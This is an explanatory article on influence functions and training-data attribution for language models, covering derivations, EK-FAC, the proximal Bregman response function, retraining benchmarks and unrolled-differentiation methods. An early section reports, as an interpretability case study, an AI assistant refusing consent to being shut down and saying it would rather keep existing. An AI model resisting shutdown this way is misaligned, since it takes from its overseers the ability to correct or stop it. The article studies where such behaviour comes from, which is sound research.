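# Influence functions and training-data attribution: how reliable they are for interpreting language models

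## What does an influence function compute, and how is it done for a large language model?

Training-data attribution methods score the examples in a model's training set by how much they contributed to the model's behaviour. One such method, the influence function, estimates how a trained model and its loss on a chosen output would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find out whether single data points had an outsized effect on the result of an analysis. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled it up to large language models at Anthropic in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

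The query is the output or behaviour whose training origins a researcher wants to trace. One query in the Anthropic work came from a conversation in which a person told an early AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it would rather go on existing and learning. The model might have been splicing together sentences from its training data, or it might have picked up a general notion of self-preservation from texts that share no wording with the answer. A researcher can't tell which from the answer alone, but a list of the training texts that did most to make the answer likely would be useful evidence.

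Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains why the company wants such lists. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers individual neurons and small circuits, works from the bottom up, and researchers have mostly applied it to small, simplified networks. Influence functions let researchers work from the top down, starting with something a large model does, such as role-play or reasoning, and tracing it back to the training data. Anthropic hopes to eventually combine the two approaches, using influential texts to find the parts of the network that learned from them.

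### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and measuring the difference. For a large language model, each run takes about as much compute as the original training, and each candidate text needs its own run. An influence function replaces these runs with a calculation at the trained model's parameters.

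The calculation uses the gradient of the loss and the Hessian. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it, and the gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast that loss rises as the parameter increases. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of that loss in each direction of the parameters. The higher the curvature in a direction, the more the training loss rises when the parameters move a given distance from the optimum in that direction.

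Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ₀ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The optimum moves by some amount Δ, and at the new optimum the slope of the reweighted loss is zero:

(average training gradient at θ₀ + Δ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0

The average training gradient is zero at θ₀ itself, because θ₀ is a minimum. A short distance Δ away it is approximately HΔ. Putting this in, and dropping terms that multiply two small quantities together, leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ₀) ≈ 0, or

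Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ₀)

Each training example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ₀). Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted effect on the query:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) · (query gradient)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of z)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the query loss, so z supported the model's answer. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang's formula gives the effect of adding weight to an example, so it has a minus sign, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect of removing one. Many papers also leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every example.

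The derivation makes three assumptions. The first is that θ₀ is a minimum, so the average training gradient there is zero. The second is that the curvature is positive in every direction. Otherwise, H may have no inverse and the optimum may not be unique. The third is that the change is small enough for the slopes and curvatures at θ₀ to still describe the loss at the new parameters. Deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions, and the dispute over what the scores mean starts there.

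Without H⁻¹, the formula would only compare two gradients, and a training example would score highly if it pushed the parameters in the same direction as the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If z pushes the parameters in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples, they offer little resistance when z is removed, so removing it has a large effect.

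"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" illustrates the effect of the Hessian with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. The full formula identified many 7s as harmful, and these were, for the model, quite unlike the test image.

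### A worked example

For example, suppose a model is a single number θ, fit to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ₀ = 4. The gradient at θ₀ for a data point x is 4 − x, and the curvature is 1 everywhere.

For the data point 10 the gradient is −6. The formula predicts that removing it will shift the fit by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 actually gives 2, a shift of −2. Now let the query be another observation at 1. Its gradient at θ₀ is 3, so the predicted change in its loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. In fact the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. The same calculation works for every data point:

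| Data point removed | Gradient at θ₀ | Predicted change in query loss | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −6 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The prediction for 10 contains two errors. First, the formula uses the curvature of all four data points, but only three quarters of it remains after the removal. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct shift of −2. Second, the formula extends the slope of the query loss in a straight line, but the loss flattens out as θ approaches 1. A shift of −1.5 lowers the query loss by 3.375, while the straight line gives 4.5. The first error makes the predicted drop in loss too small and the second makes it too large, so they partly cancel in this example.

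Removing one of four data points is a large change. With a million points, the curvature error in this model would be one part in a million. Even with four, the predictions have the right signs and rank the points correctly, and a researcher looking for the most influential texts mainly needs the ranking.

### Damping

A large network has many directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by their curvature produces very large scores. Suppose the query gradient and a training text's gradient both have a component of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.01. That direction contributes 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 1.0 to the score. Along a direction of curvature 10, the same components would contribute only 0.001. A few nearly flat directions can therefore determine the whole ranking, and a small error in their estimated curvature changes the result a lot.

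The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature before inverting it. With λ = 0.1, the flat direction contributes 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09. The steep direction's contribution hardly changes, from 0.001 to 0.00099. In effect, damping penalizes moving far from the current parameters.

Choosing how much damping to use requires judgement. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, split the estimates into high- and low-curvature components and found that good estimates depend on the low-curvature ones. Heavy damping therefore removes useful signal too. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average estimated curvature.

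They also replaced the Hessian itself. Away from a minimum, H can have negative curvature in some directions, and a small λ does not cure that. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, written G, keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the outputs as if they depended on the parameters in a straight line. Its curvature is never negative, so G + λI (where I is the identity matrix) always has an inverse. The score becomes

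(query gradient)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · (gradient of z)

### EK-FAC, one layer at a time

The remaining obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Its block of the matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing that block at four bytes per entry would take more than a petabyte, and a language model has dozens of such layers.

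Koh and Liang avoided this with LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that approximates the product of H⁻¹ and the query gradient without writing out the matrix. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of steps, and the algorithm must be run separately for each query. Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were vision networks with 300 million parameters.

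Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC, a method from research on training algorithms. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature block. It then uses the simple form of a linear layer's gradient. For a single token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient with respect to the weight connecting input i to output j is the activation of input i times the gradient at output j. For one layer, the procedure runs as follows.

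1. Run training text through the model, draw the "correct" next tokens at random from the model's own predictions, and propagate the resulting loss backwards. Record the activations that enter the layer and the gradients at its outputs. The tokens have to come from the model's predictions because, for a standard language model, the average squared gradients computed this way match G. The real next tokens would give a different matrix.
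2. Average the products of every pair of input activations to get a matrix A, and the products of every pair of output gradients to get a matrix S. Each is 4,096 by 4,096 and has about 16.8 million entries.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices, Q_A and Q_S. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of input activations, and an eigenvector of S is a pattern of output gradients. Every pairing of the two defines one direction in the space of the layer's weights, and there are exactly as many pairings as weights.
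4. Estimate the curvature along each of these directions. To do so, express sampled gradients in the new directions, square them and average. The results are the corrected eigenvalues.
5. Arrange the query gradient as a matrix V of the same shape as the layer's weights. Rotate it into the new directions by computing Q_Sᵀ V Q_A, divide each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and rotate the result back by multiplying with Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

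The output of the last step is the layer's part of (G + λI)⁻¹ times the query gradient. Multiplying this output entry by entry with the layer's gradient for a training text, then adding up the products, gives the layer's contribution to the text's influence score. The score is the sum of these contributions over all layers. Only the last step depends on the query, and it takes a few matrix multiplications. The first four steps take much more computation but run only once per model.

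The eigenvalue correction in step 4 distinguishes EK-FAC from the older method K-FAC, which multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S. That product is correct only if activations and output gradients vary independently. Suppose an input pattern and an output gradient each have a squared size of 4 on the same half of the tokens and are zero on the rest. Their squared sizes each average 2 over all tokens, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. But the squared weight gradient is 4 × 4 = 16 on half the tokens and zero on the rest, so its average is 8.

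Estimating the curvature is also harder for language models because the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to the text's length if the tokens' gradients were independent, and with the square of the length if they were identical. For texts of 512 tokens, that is a 512-fold difference. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if tokens were independent, but estimated the corrected eigenvalues from the gradients of whole texts. This correction changes only the curvature along each direction, so the directions themselves may still be somewhat wrong.

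Evidence on how much the correction matters is mixed. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of digits and measured how much each of K-FAC's successive approximations contributed to its total error. In eight-layer networks, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for between 41 and 60 percent of the error, depending on the length of training. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC. However, they had compressed the gradients beforehand and normalised the scores, so the two results do not directly conflict.

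Either way, the savings are large. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one set of corrected eigenvalues, about 50 million numbers in total. That is still three times the size of the layer, and the ratio is higher for layers that are not square, reaching 5.25 for one with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. To fit their largest model into memory, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between blocks. On a smaller model, this kind of splitting changed the scores only slightly.

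### Searching the training data

With EK-FAC, computing the curvature is no longer the main bottleneck. But each candidate text still needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for the whole training corpus would cost as much as training the model, which meant millions of dollars even in 2023. A naive search would have to repeat these computations for every query.

Grosse and colleagues first tried using TF-IDF to choose which texts to examine. TF-IDF is a classic search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. They computed influence only for the 10,000 highest-ranked texts for each query. But this filter favours overlap in wording, so it discards texts that bear on a query through a shared idea, which were among the most interesting to find. Grosse (2023), in the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*,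 called the approach "unworkable" for this reason.

Their other solution, query batching, works because the gradient of a training text does not depend on the query. A researcher can prepare many queries in advance, then compute each training gradient once, compare it with all of the queries and discard it. Storing the queries takes a lot of memory, because each one is as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues found that they could replace each layer's matrix in a query with a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices, with almost no effect on the scores. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this cuts 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000. According to Grosse, this let them run queries in batches of about 50.

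The filter was still useful as a benchmark for the unfiltered search. The team estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered texts to find ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, but this was only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed some texts with even higher scores.

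They applied the method to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In each model, they computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the embeddings and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores leave out any influence that runs through those parts.

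The models had also only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, and were smaller than the assistant that gave the answers under study. A high score for the shutdown query therefore bears on whether a pretrained model could give such an answer, not on why the finished assistant gave it.

In this setup the query is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, so the score is not meant to explain the prompt's wording. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so a researcher can see how much of a score comes from each one. Researchers can also break a score down by token, but this breakdown takes some care to read, because the highlighted token is the one just before the word the model was learning to predict, and its gradient also carries information from the rest of the text.

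Researchers still use EK-FAC regularly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, both from autumn 2026, apply it to language models with the Kronfluence software package, the first only to MLP layers. The documentation for Bergson, another software library, lists EK-FAC among several ways to approximate the curvature in *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*.

Researchers commonly normalise influence scores by gradient size, because texts with very large gradients tend to score highly on almost any query. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides each score by a measure of the size of the training text's gradient, while Sindlinger and colleagues normalise both the training text's gradient and the query's. Normalised scores rank texts by how well their gradients line up with the query's, and no longer estimate how much the loss would change if a text were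 removed.

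## Why do the scores disagree with retraining, and does that make them wrong?

Koh and Liang showed that influence functions could predict the result of leave-one-out retraining for an image classifier with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) and often got poor predictions.

They used image classifiers of increasing depth and two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). For each network, they picked a test image and found the 40 training images with the most influence on it. They then removed these one at a time, retrained, and compared the measured change in the test image's loss with the predicted change. To save time, they started each retraining run from the trained weights and ran it for 6 percent of the original number of steps.

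The table gives the Spearman correlations between the predicted and measured effects. A value of 1 means the two sets of effects come in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The "hardest" image is the test image with the highest loss, and the "median" image has a loss in the middle of the range. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Network | MNIST, hardest image | MNIST, median image | MNIST, hardest image, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest image | CIFAR-10, hardest image, no weight decay |
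|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the predictions were good for the smallest network and poor for the deep ones, and training without weight decay made them worse. On CIFAR-10, however, the predictions were better without weight decay for three of the five networks. Accuracy also varied a lot with the test image. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92.

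On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. The retraining results here were themselves doubtful, because training the model for two more passes through all the data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one training image in 1.2 million.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated some of these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, Basu and colleagues had reported that the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened a network from 8 to 50 units. Epifano and colleagues ran each Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. On larger image networks, however, they saw the same sharp drop, so the main finding held up.

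They suspected that the problem was how researchers check the scores. When they retrained an MNIST network from its trained weights, the test loss jumped around instead of settling, which suggests that the weights had left the region where the influence formula applies. They also criticised the use of rank correlation, because two of their networks both reached 0.85 even though the predicted changes in one of them were far from the true ones. Unlike the retraining problem, which could make accurate scores look wrong, a high rank correlation can overstate how accurate the scores are.

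### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the scores disagree with retraining and looked for the reasons. They set up six procedures that lead from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time:

1. Retrain without example z, starting from the original random weights (a "cold start").
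2. Retrain without z, starting from the trained weights (a "warm start").
3. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, as damping does.
4. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's current outputs.
5. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation, and the loss with a quadratic one.
6. Solve the resulting equations approximately, using the LiSSA algorithm.

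They did this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The table shows how much the network's outputs on the training data differ, on average, from one procedure to the next.

| Network and data | Starting weights (1 to 2) | Pull towards current weights (2 to 3) | Incomplete training (3 to 4) | Linearisation (4 to 5) | Approximate solver (5 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
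| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer Transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Logistic regression has a single optimum, so the influence formula works as intended. In the other models, the starting weights, the pull towards the current weights and incomplete training account for nearly all of the disagreement. Errors in the calculation itself, from linearisation and the solver, contribute very little. Their share is largest in the Transformer, the only language model in the study, at about 5 percent of the summed distances.

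The starting weights matter because a large network can fit its data equally well with many different sets of weights. Which set training reaches depends on the starting weights, so a cold start and a warm start can lead to different models for reasons unrelated to z. Basu and colleagues compared the two kinds of retraining and found little difference, but the distances in the table suggest that this isn't true in general.

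The one-parameter model with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and its optimum at 4 illustrates the effect of incomplete training. Suppose training stops early, at θ = 2. Retraining from there without the 10 leaves θ at 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the 10 seems to have no influence. But further training on all four points would have moved θ to 4, so removing the 10 actually changes the result by −2. The influence formula evaluated at θ = 2 gives ¼ × (2 − 10) = −2, which happens to be exactly right.

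Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and argue that in this respect influence functions may be more useful than retraining. To separate the two effects, they continued training twice, once with z and once without it, and took the difference. This raised the Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) with the influence scores from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, and from 0.05 to 0.69 on the clothing images. This is good evidence that the scores reflect a real effect of removing data, because neither training run uses the influence formula.

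### The proximal Bregman response function

Procedure 4 defines the quantity that Bae and colleagues think influence functions really estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θ₀ for the current parameters, whether or not training has reached a minimum. The PBRF is the change from θ₀ to the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ Dᵢ − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to their present values. The second pushes the loss on z up, and the third, where λ is the damping constant, keeps the weights close to where they are. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss on example i departs from a straight line drawn at the current output. If y₀ is the current output and y the new one,

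Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y₀) − ∇Lᵢ(y₀) · (y − y₀)

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer, this simplifies to ½(y − y₀)², which depends only on the distance from the current output y₀ and not on t. For the loss that language models use, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. θ₀ is therefore already the best solution until the loss on z changes, and extra training before then has no effect.

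In the one-parameter model stopped at θ = 2, the PBRF without damping gives a shift of about −2.67. The influence formula gives −2 because it leaves out the curvature lost when the 10 is removed. The true effect of removal is also −2, so the PBRF can differ from it even in a very simple model.

Across five image networks trained on MNIST, the Pearson correlation between influence scores and the PBRF was between 0.81 and 0.99. With warm-start retraining it was between −0.28 and 0.51, and with cold-start retraining between −0.55 and 0.45. The rank correlations with the PBRF, which matter more to a researcher who reads only the top of a ranked list, were less consistent, ranging from 0.52 for LeNet to 0.99. The poor match with retraining may also be partly due to the choice of examples, because Bae and colleagues removed random ones, and Basu and colleagues had found that scores are less accurate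 for examples with little influence.

Grosse and colleagues then tested EK-FAC against the PBRF. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA scores did, and better than a plain comparison of gradients. This supports EK-FAC as an approximation to the PBRF, but it does not show what would happen if Anthropic retrained its 52-billion-parameter model without a given text.

### Should an interpreter care about the PBRF?

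Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF from the influence formula's approximations, and linearising the PBRF gives exactly the damped formula with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The high correlations between influence scores and the PBRF therefore show that the linearisation and solver errors are small, but they don't show whether the PBRF is worth estimating.

Grosse and his colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled data, do not depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10 percent of the images in an MNIST training set, then ranked all the images by how much removing each one would affect the loss on that same image. A person who inspected the top 20 percent of the PBRF's ranking could find more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images. The influence scores worked similarly well.

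Someone interpreting a model has another reason to prefer the PBRF. Retraining from scratch produces a different model, and some of its behaviour will differ by chance. Someone who asks why an existing model refuses to be shut down wants to understand that model, and the PBRF describes how it would change if one of its training texts counted for less.

But the PBRF is less suitable for finding out how a model acquired a behaviour. Suppose a few texts early in training taught a model a basic concept, and thousands of later texts built on it. By the end of training, the model may predict the early texts so well that their gradients, and therefore their scores, are close to zero. Leaving them out from the start might still have changed the rest of training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a calculation around the final weights may miss such events, including the formation of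 complex circuits. So while a high score is some evidence that a text supports the behaviour now, a low score is weak evidence that the text played no part in how the behaviour arose.

### Is leave-one-out retraining a sound standard?

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence methods. It offers ways around four of them, which concern convexity, inverting the Hessian and the training path. For example, it proves that the influence formula does not need a convex loss. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian has an inverse, the reweighted loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, which the formula approximates. However, retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

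The remaining assumption is that a small change in an example's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the trained parameters. Schioppa and colleagues derived an upper limit on the parameter change that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. They also observed exponential growth in practice, in an image classifier and in BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of sentences.

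They then lowered the weight of individual training examples, continued training, and compared the resulting changes in loss with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the image classifier, it was lower from the start and fell steadily. The runs used the same batches in the same order, so random differences between them cannot explain the decline.

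Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of further training, and that judging them by retraining from scratch is a mistake. This fits well with the PBRF, since Bae and colleagues note that damping acts much like stopping training after a limited number of steps.

Ordinary retraining also adds randomness. Two runs on the same data give different models because they start from different weights and process the data in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each trained model as a random draw from a distribution, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. On this view, leave-one-out retraining still works but is noisy.

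Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one text raises the average loss by 0.001. A researcher would need 80,000 runs with the text and 80,000 without it to make this difference twice as large as its standard error. The difference between two single runs would be almost entirely noise, so even a perfect attribution method would correlate poorly with it.

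Looking at the whole distribution can also reveal effects that don't show up in the average. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who again include Grosse, also offer a new justification for the influence formula. They start from unrolled differentiation, which computes an example's effect by differentiating through the steps of the training run. They prove that if the run is long enough and settles in a local minimum, the result approaches the influence formula, apart from movement in completely flat directions. In a test on a small regression dataset, the two methods' results had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

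The theorem requires the example's effect on the parameters to stay bounded throughout training, though it does not require a convex loss. The exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured makes this condition doubtful for ordinary runs. Language model training also tends to stop well before it reaches a minimum.

Even without noise, leave-one-out retraining can miss data that matters. If a model can learn the same fact from two texts, removing either one alone may change almost nothing, so neither appears influential. Sindlinger and colleagues list these missed group effects as one reason to doubt the leave-one-out standard.

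Research on image generators suggests that this may be common. According to Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found that most images from generators with large training sets cannot be traced to the training data. They call this "attribution decay". *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows an image from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, alongside every version the model would have produced if one of the artists had been left out.

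In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford says that earlier methods were approximate, while theirs deletes data and all its influence exactly. Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If this is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

This argument is sound for single pieces of data, but it leaves open whether the output depends on groups of them. An image may stay the same when any one source is removed, because many similar sources remain, yet change completely when all of them are removed. Removing an artist's entire work is a stronger test than removing one picture, but other artists' work can share its styles and subjects. Checking whether the image changes is also a coarse test. Influence scores for language models estimate changes in the probability of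 an output, which can shift without changing the output itself.

Removing larger groups of examples would help with both redundancy and noise, and Basu and colleagues had already suggested it for ImageNet. But the influence formula is designed for small changes. As Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the linearisation error rose sharply.

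## How accurately do current methods predict the effect of removing data?

Researchers now usually test attribution methods by removing many training examples at once, because larger effects are easier to distinguish from the randomness of retraining. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers compute for one query as follows.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Recent tests leave out anywhere from 1 percent to half of the data.
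2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples left out. The sum is the predicted change in loss.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured changes.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is an average over many queries. An LDS of 1 means the attribution method ranks the removals perfectly by their effect, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

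For example, in the one-parameter model with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a query at 1, two of the four points can be removed in six ways. Each prediction below is the sum of two single-point scores from the first worked example.

| Points removed | Predicted change in query loss | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 10.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.25 | 5.63 |
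| 1 and 10 | −2.25 | −3.38 |
| 2 and 10 | −3.00 | −4.00 |
| 3 and 10 | −3.75 | −4.38 |

The removals rank in the same order in both columns, so the LDS is 1, even though the first prediction is only about a third of the true change. A high LDS also doesn't guarantee accuracy for single examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the correlation dropped sharply for every method tested when each retraining run left out just one example.

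There are two ways to deal with the randomness of retraining. One is to train several models on each subset and average their losses, which takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for a single experiment. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduces the other, which is to fix the starting weights and data order so that only the choice of data can change the result. This suits someone who wants to understand one existing model. But a high LDS in this setting doesn't show that the same texts would matter in a new training run.

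### Differentiating through the training run

The most accurate methods use unrolled differentiation. Grosse, in *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, gives two reasons for using them: Hessians of large networks are hard to compute with, and influence functions cannot capture the optimiser's "implicit bias" (its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well). Influence functions also cannot separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning.

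Suppose a model trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B, and an example with gradient g appears at step k. Giving the example slightly more weight shifts the parameters in proportion to −(η/B) · g. Each later step t then multiplies the shift by (I − ηHₜ), where Hₜ is the curvature at that step. After T steps, the shift per unit of extra weight is

−(η/B) · (I − ηH_{T−1}) ··· (I − ηH_{k+1}) · g

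With a learning rate of 0.1, each step preserves 90 percent of the shift along a direction of curvature 1, so about 0.5 percent remains after 50 steps. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, about 95 percent remains after the same number of steps. An example's effect therefore depends on when it appeared and how long training continued, but the ordinary influence formula includes neither.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes such effects exactly, even for more complicated optimisers. It starts with the query gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. One backward pass gives a score for every training example.

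This requires the parameters and the optimiser's internal state at every step. Storing all of them would take too much space, so the algorithm saves a few and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on a small image classifier, MAGIC still needed less computation than EK-FAC, but its total computation grows with every additional query.

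*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by passing weighted combinations of queries through training together, then estimating each query's scores from the results. Its methods outperformed the tested alternatives on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but it predicts the effect of removing data by extrapolating in a straight line. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Across their experiments, MAGIC's accuracy declined as they increased the share of data removed, up to a maximum of 20 percent.

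The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training setups are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of any data used in those steps.

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a cheaper approximation. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Over a segment of K steps, it multiplies a gradient component along a direction of curvature σ by

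(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is about 9.5 for a curvature of 0.01 and 0.1 for a curvature of 10. The damped influence formula with λ = 0.1 gives 9.1 and 0.099. The two roughly agree when λ = 1/(ηK), so SOURCE with a single segment is close to an ordinary influence function whose damping is set by the length of training. With more segments, it can also account for changes during the run.

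In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints (saved copies of the model) grouped into three segments, and used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, or three times as much if SOURCE first averages the parameters within each segment. SOURCE had the clearest advantage over influence functions on models that had trained only briefly or on two datasets in sequence. One public release, *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, provides the checkpoints and full optimiser states the method needs, saved every 291 steps of a 1,746-step run.

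### Methods that use only the final model

Many models come without checkpoints, so researchers have also tried to improve influence functions themselves. EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions cause errors that extra computation cannot remove. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA avoid these errors but are slow. ASTRA, from Wang and colleagues, combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver.

ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer, multiplies it by a more accurate estimate of the curvature, and subtracts the result from the query gradient. It then uses EK-FAC to turn that gap into a correction, adds the correction to the answer, and repeats. Suppose the damped curvature is 2, EK-FAC estimates it as 2.5, and the query gradient is 1. The right answer is 1/2 = 0.5, but EK-FAC gives 1/2.5 = 0.4. Since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the gap is 0.2, and adding 0.2/2.5 = 0.08 gives 0.48. Another round gives 0.496. In real networks,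 where the steps have to be smaller, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

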